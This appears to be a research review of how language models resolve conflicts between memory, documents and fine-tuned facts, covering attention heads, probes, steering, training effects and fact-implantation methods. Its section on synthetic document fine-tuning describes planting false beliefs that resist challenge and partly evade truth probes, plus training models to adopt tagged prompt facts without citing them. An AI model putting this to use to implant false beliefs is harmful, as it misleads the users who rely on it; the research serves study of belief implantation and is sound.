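A head that lowers the score of a false word might be detecting falsehood, or it might be lowering the score of any word the model is about to copy. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested this by putting the true answer in the first sentence, so that copying gave the right result. Strengthening the same heads then made GPT-2 less accurate, and at ten times the normal attention it gave the right answer less than 70% of the time. The heads therefore suppress copying whether or not the copied statement is true.

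Campregher and colleagues also found that in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the right answer, as "Apple A5" contains "Apple". With the heads at ten times normal strength, GPT-2 gave the right answer in 71% of these cases but in only 23% of the others. Much of the apparent recall was therefore copying from elsewhere in the prompt. The difference was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, which stores more facts.

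The heads' roles also depended on the topic. One Pythia head favored the false word when the answer was a place and the true word when it was a language. Its effect averaged close to zero across all topics, so earlier studies could easily have overlooked it.

### One head, two roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, showed that a head's role can also change for the same fact when only the document changes. They gave Gemma-2b documents that named false capitals, either in a single sentence or in a fluent paragraph with supporting detail. They ranked the memory heads by how much switching each one off helped the document's answer in the single-sentence test, then repeated the test with the paragraph.

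Two of the top four heads reversed roles. Switching off one head in layer 9 raised the probability of the document's answer by 13 percentage points with the sentence but lowered it by 17 with the paragraph, so it acted as a memory head in the first case and a context head in the second. Li and colleagues call this superposition, because the same head carries both kinds of information and its effect depends on what earlier layers have added to the residual stream.

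Superposition also explains why changes that help individually can fail when combined. Li and colleagues identified heads for which switching off any one raised the probability of the remembered answer. With the fluent paragraph, switching off the best head raised that probability from 3% to 12%, and switching off the best three raised it to 24%, but switching off ten raised it to only 14%.

They explain this with a simplified transformer that has two layers, each with one attention head. After training on both recall and copying, the second head can do either. When a false statement is present, both heads look like context heads. But the second head depends on the first to copy, so removing the first makes the second recall the fact instead. Removing both heads eliminates both recall and copying.

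Their method, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), avoids both problems:

1. It tests every head on just four examples covering the different kinds of conflict. It keeps a small number of heads, for example five, that push the answer the desired way in all of them.
2. It runs the model on the user's prompt and saves the output of those heads.
3. It runs the model again and adds a scaled copy of the saved outputs, with a positive or negative sign. The size of each change therefore comes from a run that nobody has altered.

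In the three models with the most detailed results, the fluent paragraph had reduced correct answers from memory to 0.4% or less, averaged over six kinds of facts. JuICE raised this average to between 73% and 85%. PH3 raised it to between 39% and 55%, although it used 200 examples to choose its attention heads. JuICE chose its heads using only facts about capitals, and the same heads also worked for book authors and company founders. When used to favour the context over memory, JuICE raised the average share of answers that followed the context from between 35% and 45% to about 66%. This was higher than the share for contrastive decoding, which alters the output probabilities instead.

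JuICE requires two runs of the model for each answer and access to the model's internals. The operator also has to choose in advance whether to favor memory or the document, although neither is always right.

### Reading a conflict from the stream

A system would need to detect a conflict before changing an answer. Researchers use a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers in the residual stream, to test whether conflicts can be detected. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of those numbers and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. If the probe predicts conflicts well on new examples, the residual stream contains information about conflicts.

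Two 2024 papers examine the residual stream at the last position, just before the model generates its answer. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, the accuracy of a conflict probe rose up to the middle layers and then declined. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* likewise found no sign of the conflict in the early layers. It also found that, from layer 20 to layer 30, the stream's values were more skewed when the model was about to use the context than when it was about to use memory. A probe might therefore predict which source the model will follow, which is a different task from detecting that the sources disagree. Predicting whether the model will tell the user about the conflict needs a separate probe.

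### Deprecated functions

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, applied these methods to programming instead of trivia. A model's memory of a software library is often out of date. They tested general-purpose Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. Each model first wrote a Python solution to a standard exercise. The researchers then picked a function or operator from that solution and gave the model the exercise again, with a one-line notice that Python had removed that function or operator. Some notices also named a replacement.

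The models mostly ignored notices that a function or operator had been removed. The 8B model kept using the function 83% of the time and the operator 89% of the time. When the notice named a replacement, the share of cases in which the model used only the old function fell to 52%, but it used both functions in another 14%, and that code never passed the tests. Ignoring the notices was partly reasonable, since they were false and Python is unlikely to drop a basic operator. Real release notes would be longer and more credible.

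Probes did very well on the kind of material they were trained on. For the 8B model, accuracy on questions about capitals and Olympic winners rose from 66% in the first layer to 99% in the last. On code, accuracy was 98% by the sixth layer and 100% from the thirteenth.

The probes probably detected whether the prompt contained a contradiction, although according to the paper they identify the source behind the answer. The paper's data consist of conflicting and true statements. About 67% of the trivia statements are conflicting, so a probe that always predicted "conflict" would score 67%, almost exactly the first-layer result. Since every statement followed a template, the probes may also have learned some of the wording.

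Bae and colleagues also tested probes trained on the trivia questions on code, where guessing would score 50%. Probes at most layers scored close to that. The best result, 80.65%, came from one layer of the 8B model, and the layers on either side scored 63% and 73%. The probe at one layer of the 3B model scored only 28%, so it had the two classes largely reversed.

Bae and colleagues then tried activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the stream while the model runs. They took the average difference in the stream between conflicting and ordinary prompts, kept the part along the probe's direction, and added or subtracted it. They measured success as the share of answers that switched to the intended source, among those that hadn't already followed it.

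Steering with the probes rarely switched the models' answers. When a trivia probe steered the 8B model on code, 25% of attempts to switch it toward memory succeeded, as did 9% of attempts to switch it toward the notice, for an overall rate of 12.6%. The abstract presents 12.6% as an improvement over a random baseline, but the results table gives it as the success rate. The best overall rate on any task was 23%, for the 3B model on capitals. On the same task, the 8B model switched only 2% of the time, even though its probes were nearly perfect.

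The choice of layer may be one reason. Bae and colleagues steered at the layer where the probe was most accurate, and *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) warns that layers chosen this way can transfer poorly.

### Do steering and probes transfer?

Newer steering results are better. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, used only questions that the model answered correctly in five wordings but got wrong after reading a false passage. They averaged the stream separately with and without the passage and used the difference as their steering direction. They applied it only at the layer where the angle between the two averages was largest. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched each source on NQ-Swap, a set of passages with swapped names.

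| Model | Memory, unsteered | Steered toward memory | Document, unsteered | Steered toward document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 | 54.6 | 36.7 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8 | 80.9 | 52.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2 | 59.0 | 45.8 | 60.2 |

Every model shifted as intended, but by very different amounts. Lou and colleagues report that the same direction also helped models use retrieved documents, long conversation histories and explicit rules. These tasks are much closer to an assistant's work than naming capitals. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) tested steering for retrieval on only 80 examples and found partial control, with gains that varied by model.

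Successful steering doesn't prove that the unaltered model chooses between sources in this way, because a strong enough push may work along a direction the model hardly uses. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) designed a test for this. They stated the same falsehood with high authority ("The grass is definitely purple") or low authority ("There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple") and found the direction in the stream that separated the two. They then swapped the values that naturally occurred along that direction between matching prompts, rather than pushing by an arbitrary amount.

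On average, each swap closed 34% of the gap in context-following between high and low authority in Qwen2.5-7B, 28% in Llama-3.1-8B and 15% in OLMo-2-7B. The reported figures are twice as large (68%, 56% and 30%) because they add the effects of swapping both ways. Similar swaps along random directions did almost nothing, so the models do use this information, but it accounts for only part of their choice.

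The direction transferred poorly. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colors closed 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for one learned from materials. In another test, Shih and colleagues moved directions between questions about countries and questions about US states. The directions still distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly, but changing the stream along them at any single layer shifted the model's choices by less than 4 percentage points. A probe can therefore detect information that has little effect on the answer, at least at the layer probed.

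For a company, this work is most useful for explaining why an assistant's behavior changes with the wording of a document or question. A company could plausibly build a conflict detector from a probe if it runs an open-weight model and trains the probe on its own documents, but the results on code suggest that the detector would need retesting on each new kind of material. Customers of commercial models usually lack the access to the network's internal activations that a probe requires.

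The experiments also did not trace how fine-tuned facts, one of the three sources in the expenses example, compete with pretrained memory and a document. *Where Knowledge Collides* found only two notable earlier studies of conflicts within the weights. It is unknown whether last year's 60 days, learned in fine-tuning, would reach the final position through the same heads as the 30 from pretraining.

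## How pretraining and instruction tuning set the balance

The attention heads that copy from a document and those that recall facts both develop during training, as does the balance between them. In pretraining, a model learns to use its context because this makes the next word easier to predict, though it is never explicitly taught to consult documents. Instruction tuning then changes how much the model relies on its context.

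### Why a model learns to copy

Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which for each token is:

loss = −log P(next token, given the text before it)

During pretraining, a model's loss on a token is near zero when it gives that token a probability near 1. Suppose the training text includes a company handbook that gives a 45-day deadline in its summary and again in a later chapter. The number doesn't appear before the summary, so the model can predict it confidently there only if its weights already hold the fact. In the later chapter, the model can also copy the number from the summary, even if the company appears nowhere else in the training text. Pretraining therefore rewards recall when a document states a fact once, and also rewards copying when the document repeats it.

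In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, a birth city, a university and a field of study, in varied wording so that the model could not pass a test by completing a memorized sentence. Every 100 training steps, they ran three tests on samples of 200 people. To measure recall, they asked about people from the training text without supplying a document. To measure reading, they supplied biographies of three people the model had never encountered and asked about one of them. To create a conflict, they supplied the biography of a person from the training text with randomly changed details.

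| Training text | Reading about new people | Answer in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact once per document | Fails | From memory |
| Facts repeated within documents | Succeeds | From the document |
| Repeated, with 1% errors | 31.5% correct at the end | From the document early in training, from memory later |
| Repeated, with 1% errors, and some people far more common than others | 84.0% correct at the end | From memory for common people, from the document for rare ones |

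In the repetitive version, each training document contained two differently worded biographies of each of three people, with the six paragraphs in random order. Because the people were mixed, the model couldn't just copy the last birth date it had seen. It learned to use the document before it learned to recall facts from memory. The same copying skill works for every document, whereas recall requires both a circuit and each person's facts, which Zucchet and colleagues had found to be slow to develop. But when the document conflicted with its memory, the model followed the document even on facts it had memorized well. Without a document, it gave the right answer an average probability of 0.998.

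Errors in the training documents shifted the model's preference from copying to memory. Kim and colleagues replaced 1% of the details in the earlier biography with random values and left the later one correct. A model that always copies is then right 99% of the time, so recall gives a lower loss for any fact the model can recall more reliably than that. The preference shifted as recall improved, but the model also lost much of its ability to read answers from documents. When it answered questions about new people, its attention had moved from the detail in the document to the person's name, although it had nothing to recall about them. With 10% errors, reading accuracy ended at 14.1%.

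Real text mentions a few subjects often and most subjects rarely, so the researchers stopped showing every person equally often and made each person's frequency proportional to 1 ÷ rank. With 50,000 people, the most common 5% then receive about 74% of the mentions. The model never learned the rare people well enough to do without documents, and it kept its ability to read them. With uneven frequencies but no errors, the model favored the document however confident its memory was. With both uneven frequencies and errors, the share of conflicts it answered from memory was about 33 percentage points higher for the facts it was most sure of than for those it was least sure of.

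The amounts of error and unevenness matter too. With 10% errors, reading accuracy reached only 57.4% even with uneven frequencies, and with a much steeper distribution (1 ÷ rank²) recall never developed. Kim and colleagues warn that aggressive deduplication and balancing of training text may damage a model's use of both sources. Their experiments support this for repetition inside a document, but they did not vary the number of copies across a collection, which is mostly what deduplication reduces.

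### The same sequence in real pretraining

To see whether ordinary models develop in this order, Kim and colleagues tested saved versions of Pythia and OLMo-7B from different points in pretraining. They tested recall and conflicts with real capitals, and reading with 100 invented countries. Reading again appeared before recall. When the prompt gave a false capital, the models at first repeated it, then increasingly answered from memory as pretraining continued. At the end of pretraining, Pythia could still use the prompt to answer questions about invented countries, unlike the small model trained on errors alone. The largest Pythia models finished with the strongest preference for memory.

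This agrees with the controlled experiments but doesn't show that the same three properties were responsible, since nobody changed the real pretraining text. Capitals are also among the most repeated facts on the web. The final preference may also depend on prompt wording, as it did in Fouilhé and colleagues' tests.

The context length used in training also affects what a model stores in its weights. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) pretrained models with 20 million to 750 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of long books, cut into pieces of 512 to 32,768 tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions without documents peaked with pieces of about 2,048 tokens and declined with longer ones. When the context contains more of the relevant information, a model can reach the same loss with less of it in the weights. The model doesn't have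 to use the extra text, so a longer context cannot increase the minimum it must store to reach a given loss.

### Instruction tuning in 2024: a rise, then a fall

Developers turn a pretrained model, known as a base model, into an assistant through post-training. This usually begins with instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that instruction tuning made models follow documents more closely only at first, even though many of the example requests come with a text to work from.

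One study tuned Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three public datasets and tested them during tuning with texts that contradicted what they had learned in pretraining. On the TULU dataset, Llama2-7B's context-following rate rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. Meanwhile, its average score on standard tests of math, knowledge, reading and reasoning kept improving.

New facts learned during tuning did not explain the fall. About 5% of the examples in the Alpaca dataset named countries or capitals, but the fall on questions about capitals remained after the researchers removed them. The fall also remained when they kept only examples that came with a text, so a shortage of such examples did not explain it either.

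Instruction tuning can first increase a model's reliance on the text it is given and then reduce it, because some training examples can be answered without the text. If a text says that Einstein loved playing the violin and the question asks which instrument he played, the model can answer from the text or from memory. If the same text is about an unknown person called Emmy, the model needs the text. Early in tuning, examples like Emmy's have the highest loss and drive most of the change in the weights, so the model learns to attend to the text. Once it handles those well, examples like Einstein's contribute more, and the model can further reduce its loss on them by using its memory.

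Goyal and colleagues proved that this can happen in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its input is a document word (Bangkok), a subject (Thailand) and a relation (capital). Leaving out the relation's own small contribution, the score of an answer a is:

score(a) = attention to document × document's support for a + attention to subject × memory's support for a

In examples like the Einstein one, both terms support the same answer but memory supports it more strongly, so training moves attention toward the subject. If a document later contradicts memory, the extra attention to the subject raises the score of the remembered answer. A test of this explanation in Llama2-7B removed the quarter of Alpaca examples whose responses were easiest to predict without the text, and context-following then hardly fell.

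These results no longer describe models in use, because all three base models date from 2023 and developers have changed post-training considerably since then. The mechanism could still operate wherever tuning data contains many redundant documents.

Even for the same base model and dataset, the reported effect depends on when and how researchers measure it. Kim and colleagues also tuned Pythia-6.9B on TULU, along with OLMo-7B, and reported that both models moved from memory toward the document. They compared the models only before and after tuning, so they could not have seen a rise and fall in between. In Goyal and colleagues' test, Llama2-7B ended slightly above its starting point, which would look like an increase in a before-and-after comparison.

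Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* that tuned models became worse at using supplied text when the prompt had a chat template, the markers around each message. They suspected that the models had learned to give the user's text too little weight, because few examples in three common tuning datasets depended on it.

Tuning with documents that are more useful has the opposite effect. Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights on questions about health, economics, law and psychology, always with eight documents in the prompt. Models tuned with all eight documents from the question's own field later did better with documents that supported the right answer than models tuned with documents from other fields. They also did worse without documents and were misled more often by documents that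 supported a wrong answer. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, by Lee, Yoon and colleagues, likewise reports that training with supplied text makes models rely more on that text and less on their memory. These shifts occur even when developers don't intend them, though developers can also train a model specifically to handle conflicts.

### Different directions in different families

Two papers from September 2026 compared base models with their developers' post-trained versions. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) presented the same false fact either in one sentence ("Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball") or in a longer passage with supporting detail. The table gives the context-following rate in percent.

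| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Tuning made all three models much more likely to reject the bare sentence but left them almost as easy to persuade with a passage. It mainly changed the strength of existing attention heads, since most of the heads that mattered in the base model still mattered in the tuned one. Pandere and colleagues consider it sensible for a model to reject an unsupported falsehood. However, all their sentences were false, so the test can't show whether a tuned model would accept a true one. They acknowledge that the same skepticism could make a model reject a correct update that a document states briefly.

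Fouilhé and colleagues found that post-training did not consistently raise or lower the share of answers that models drew from memory. Averaged over six kinds of facts, the share fell by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and rose by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. It fell by 5.0 points in the Reasoning versions of Ministral-3, which come from the same base models as the Instruct versions. On capitals alone, the shares for the Instruct and Reasoning versions differed by 55 points after post-training.

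The effect of post-training varied with model size even within a family. On questions about book authors, it reduced Qwen3-8B's use of memory by about 60 points but slightly increased Qwen3-14B's. The model generation may matter too. Post-training moved Qwen-2.5-3B strongly toward memory in Pandere and colleagues' test, which was mostly about athletes and their sports, but it barely changed Qwen3-4B on that topic in Fouilhé and colleagues' test. The two papers took their questions from the same dataset but selected them differently, so the models may not account for the whole difference.

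Neither paper used chat templates, so given Wang and colleagues' result, these shifts could differ in size and even direction in a working assistant.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied its effect on the balance between prior knowledge and new evidence in a text game. A key normally opens a chest 80% of the time, but in a share ν of games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After k failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is:

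P(changed) = ν ÷ (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k)

For ν = 5%, the formula gives 21% after one failure and 57% after two, and the hammer becomes the better choice at about 44%. Small models trained from scratch on such games gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two, close to the formula. Reinforcement learning changed these figures to 10% and 77%. It strengthened the old habit after one failure and the response to new evidence after two, depending on which earned more reward.

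This worked only if the model already tried the hammer often enough to be rewarded for it. When the training games showed the switch in at most 1 of 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 runs learned it, and reinforcement learning made it even rarer. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it from games that showed it in 1 of 232 such decisions. If large models behave similarly with documents, which the experiment didn't test, rewarding correct answers won't teach a model to accept surprising documents if it almost never does so already.

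### Rerunning conflict tests at each upgrade

A company that upgrades the model behind its assistant may therefore get different answers from the same documents and instructions, even if the new model scores higher on general benchmarks. The same can happen when it switches between the instruct and reasoning versions of one model. Before each change, it should rerun the same set of conflict questions through the complete assistant, with its usual system prompt and chat template.

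The test set should include short notices as well as full policies. For the expenses deadline, one test would supply the whole travel policy and another only the line "Claims are now due within 45 days." A new model might answer 45 days on the first test and go back to 30 days on the second.

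## Facts added by fine-tuning, and how they fare against memory and documents

A company that fine-tunes its assistant on last year's handbook wants the model to answer "60 days" instead of the "30 days" it learned in pretraining. At least four methods can put such a fact into the weights, and they differ in what the model can do with it afterwards. The model may give the fact for one wording of a question but not another, or it may use the fact to answer questions that never mention it. Even when a fact is firmly implanted, the model often follows a retrieved document that contradicts it.

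### Question-answer tuning

The most direct way to add a fact is to train the model on a question paired with its answer, such as "How long do I have to claim travel expenses?" and "60 days". Many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter.

A LoRA adapter can learn thousands of new facts, but how many it learns can depend on the rest of its training data. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) found that adapters learned at least 97% of the new facts in sets of up to 500. With 3,000 new facts, adapters also trained on ten paraphrases of each fact learned 99% of them. Adapters trained instead on ten already familiar facts for each new one had learned only 48% after ten passes through the data, which the paper attributes to slower learning rather than a limit on capacity.

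Kaplan and colleagues found that models lost accuracy on other facts as they absorbed the new ones, and that the loss levelled off once the new facts were learned. The loss had not yet begun in the first one or two training passes, when the models were mostly learning the question format. Stopping early would therefore avoid the loss only by leaving the new facts unlearned.

A model may also fail to produce a fine-tuned fact when a request takes an unfamiliar form, but this weakness looks easier to fix. Jang and colleagues found that a little training on a new form of request also helped with facts that had not appeared in that form during training. A company may therefore need to write question versions of only some of its policies.

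### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining trains the model to predict each next token of the handbook itself. Nobody has to write questions, but the model often can't recall the facts when it needs them. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) traces this to the training objective. If "60 days" follows several paragraphs about travel and receipts, the model learns to predict the number when those paragraphs come first, but an employee's one-line question doesn't include them. The paper's remedy also trains the model to make the same prediction from a short query as from the full text.

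Varied training text helps too. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one after another, then tested the first nineteen with questions that included paraphrases and applications. Models trained on varied examples got 36.8% right, compared with 2.9% for models trained on repeated statements. Under either method, a model fine-tuned on each new company policy as the board approves it could lose most of the earlier ones.

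When a rule changes, the old answer remains correct for the earlier period. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) tested this with facts that change over time, using training text that contained both the old and new versions. When a question named the earlier period, the model scored 0.782 after continued pretraining alone. Adding a form of preference training, which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable, raised this to 0.954. Methods that edit the weights directly scored 0.303 at most. The standard version of preference training did harm, because most of its pairs differed only in style, and making the worse answer less probable also weakened the fact they shared. An employee who traveled before the deadline changed could get the right answer from the weights, but only if the company had trained the model on both rules and their dates.

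### Direct weight editing

Weight editing changes a fact without training on documents. A typical method finds the numbers that represent the subject, such as "travel expenses", and recalculates the weights of a feed-forward layer so that these numbers lead to "60 days". *K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent methods can edit thousands of facts at once but fail to update related information. An edited model might state the 60-day limit correctly and still tell an employee on day 50 that she is too late.

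Researchers usually test an edited model by giving it only the question. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) placed other text before the question and found that closely related words in that text distracted models from the edited fact. *SAKE* (2025) used prompts that cast doubt on the new answer or suggested the old one. Both ROME, an established editing method, and stating the new fact in the prompt were less robust to these prompts than the paper's own method. Both weaknesses matter in practice because an assistant's prompt is full of other text and its users sometimes argue with it.

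An update can also create an intra-memory conflict, in which the model still gives the old answer to some wordings of a question. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) updated single facts in Qwen3-4B and then asked about them in new wordings. On one set of facts, the model gave the outdated answer 8.6% of the time after an edit with MEMIT, another established method, and 9.8% of the time after LoRA training. The paper's own method reduced this to 1.3%.

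Training on both answers makes the conflict much worse. *Where Knowledge Collides* fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on contradictory biographies, and the model gave each of the two answers a probability of about 37%, compared with 60% for the answer when the training contained no contradiction. A model that a company fine-tunes on two years of undated handbooks could similarly give 60 days and 45 days nearly equal probability.

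### Synthetic documents and belief depth

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on thousands of generated documents that treat the new fact as true. In *Believe It or Not* (October 2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues compared it with prompting and weight editing by implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. To produce the SDF documents, a language model described a world in which the fact was true, then wrote news articles, textbook passages and academic papers set in that world. The training set combined 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts. For prompting, the researchers used the most convincing of 20 system prompts written by Claude.

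Researchers have measured belief depth, which is how much an implanted fact behaves like one from pretraining. "Belief" here refers only to what the model does and computes.

Their first test, of generality, checked whether the model used the implanted fact in tasks that didn't mention it. For example, after learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on maintenance. Edited models mostly didn't use the implanted fact, while prompted and SDF models mostly did, though less reliably when it was egregiously false.

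The second test measured robustness. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should rely on common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted and edited models tended to abandon the fact, while SDF models kept most of their facts and often argued back. More reasoning didn't dislodge the facts either. Qwen3-32B reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens and switched sides while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

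The third test examined internal representations with linear probes trained to separate true statements from false ones. With both prompting and SDF, the probes usually classified the implanted fact as true and the original fact as false. Slocum and colleagues then ran a stricter test in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes specifically to detect implanted falsehoods and tested them on subjects left out of the training. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed every invented event dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five conceivable events from before it.

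Facts that contradicted basic world knowledge stayed brittle even with SDF. One model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but recognized it as false when critiquing a text that stated it. The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim predicted much of SDF's success (r² near 0.6 on most measures). Implausible facts also needed more varied text. For one of them, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, reduced belief from 80% to 50%.

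A likely reason for the brittleness, though these results don't establish it, is that the model has learned many other things about orbits, tides and satellites that depend on the real law, and the new documents leave most of them intact. Asking the model to scrutinize the false law then brings up the contradictions. Another implanted fact, a false result for a 2022 vote in Kansas, conflicts with far less of what the model has learned.

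### What this means for a company's unusual rules

None of the 24 facts was a company policy, but the results suggest that contradicting common practice is not a serious obstacle to implanting one. Public handbooks may usually give 30 days, but 60 is plausible, so SDF would probably implant it well. A fact that is true inside the company but looks false everywhere else, such as a "quarter" that lasts four months, is harder. A model might use that definition in routine answers but go back to three months when a user questions it.

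With the number of training documents fixed at 40,000, making them more varied had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of a fact in indirect ones. A mix of generated memos, staff questions and worked examples should therefore work better than paraphrases of one handbook paragraph. The model typically came to believe a fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and generating all 40,000 cost about $80 per fact.

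The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made no clear difference. Even labeling every document at the top as synthetic and meant to instill a falsehood had little or no effect on whether the model learned the plausible facts. When a model is fine-tuned on an archive, a "superseded" stamp on an old policy may therefore not stop it from learning the policy as current.

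Basic SDF also made models mention the implanted fact in answers on distantly related subjects, though mixing in web text and starting each document with a special marker greatly reduced this. In tests on the older PaLM-8B, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) found that facts contradicting the model's existing knowledge affected answers to unrelated prompts and persisted longer under further training than mundane or scrambled facts did.

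### Training a model to treat its prompt as memory

SDF needs a new training run for each fact or set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this by training one model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. In their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, every training document follows a system prompt whose tag contains the fact the document assumes. The loss covers only the document, so the model learns to write as if the tagged fact were true. The researchers then tested the model on false facts absent from training.

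The belief rate is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions, the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. These test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower on false facts from two public datasets.

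The starting figure of 0.09 understates how often the untrained model followed the prompt. In a smaller test, it acted on the false fact in 30% of responses, but it did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. Part of the increase after training therefore came from the model no longer citing the prompt. That is useful for the safety tests the researchers had in mind, but a company would want its assistant to cite its sources.

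The new beliefs were also weaker than those from ordinary SDF. In one test, when a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources contradicted the fact, the model abandoned it more often than models trained on that fact alone, though less often than the original model with the same prompt. Reinforcement learning that penalized any mention of the tag made the beliefs more resistant to this challenge, but still less so than ordinary SDF. The model did worst on egregious falsehoods and on events after its cutoff, which it tended to attribute to the prompt because it had no memory of them.

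Training can therefore make a model treat text in its prompt more like its own memory. The model at first treated the sentence as a quoted claim, but after training it treated the same sentence, in the same part of the prompt, almost as its own knowledge on many questions. At higher learning rates, it began to treat false facts as true even when the tag was absent.

### The same document in the weights and in the context

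Parametric RAG converts each retrieved document into an adapter and adds it to the model, either instead of the text or alongside it. In *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter for each passage on a rewritten version of the passage and three question-answer pairs. They then asked 600 questions about 2025 news that the models had not seen in training. Qwen2.5-7B answered 15.8% correctly with neither adapters nor text, 20.3% with the adapters alone, 69.8% with the text alone and 77.2% with both.

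Larger adapters probably do better. In *Where Should a Document Live* (2026), Gemma-3-12B scored 50.8 with a document in an adapter and 68.9 with the same document in its context. These adapters had a rank of 64, while Tang and colleagues used a rank of 2. An adapter's number of weights is proportional to its rank.

In *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis*, Derehag (2026) studied adapters that a second network generates directly from a document. Among questions that a model answered correctly from the text but wrongly with the adapter, 46% of the wrong answers were the right answer to a different question about the same passage. For example, an assistant might give an employee a policy's approval period when she asked for its deadline. Adding adapters for irrelevant documents reduced accuracy sharply, while adding irrelevant text to the context reduced it much less.

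To test conflicts with pretrained memory, Tang and colleagues used 900 questions whose passages contained false but plausible names. All three models tested followed the passages most often with both the adapter and the text, less often with the text alone, and less often still with the adapter alone.

One explanation is that storing the new fact in the adapter weakens the old memory, so the model is more likely to follow the document. Another is that the adapter mainly makes the model better at using any passage. *Mostly Reading* (2026) supports the second explanation. When its adapters were trained on a document paired with questions about a different one, they stored little of the document they had trained on. They still gave 59% of the usual improvement on questions answered with that document in the context. Derehag also cites the paper's finding that merging sixteen or more adapters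 preserved 87–89% of the improvement with the text present, but only 12–16% of the improvement on fill-in-the-blank tests of stored content.

Tang and colleagues ran their own check by training a single general adapter on 400 examples. Combined with the text, it did worse than the document-specific adapters in five of six comparisons, which suggests that stored content helps. It did better in the sixth, on Qwen2.5-1.5B (47.3% against 40.0%). These comparisons used ordinary questions that required several facts, so it remains unclear how much stored content contributed in the conflict test.

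In every case, the adapter and the text came from the same passage. Combining them may therefore stop helping, or may do harm, when the adapter was trained on an older version of the document.

### Fine-tuning against retrieval on new facts

In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three older 7B models on questions about events in 2024, after the models' cutoffs. Each question required more than one fact and had four answer options, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives accuracy in percent.

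| Model | No added knowledge | Continued pretraining | RAG | Question-answer tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama2-7B-Instruct | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

Question-answer tuning seems to perform best, but the comparison favors it. The tuned models had an added component that could only choose among the four options, which an employee asking a question wouldn't supply. They had also practiced on questions about the same collection of events, so they may have learned both what happened in 2024 and how language models write right and wrong options. The RAG models had no such training and had to work from the four passages that the search ranked highest.

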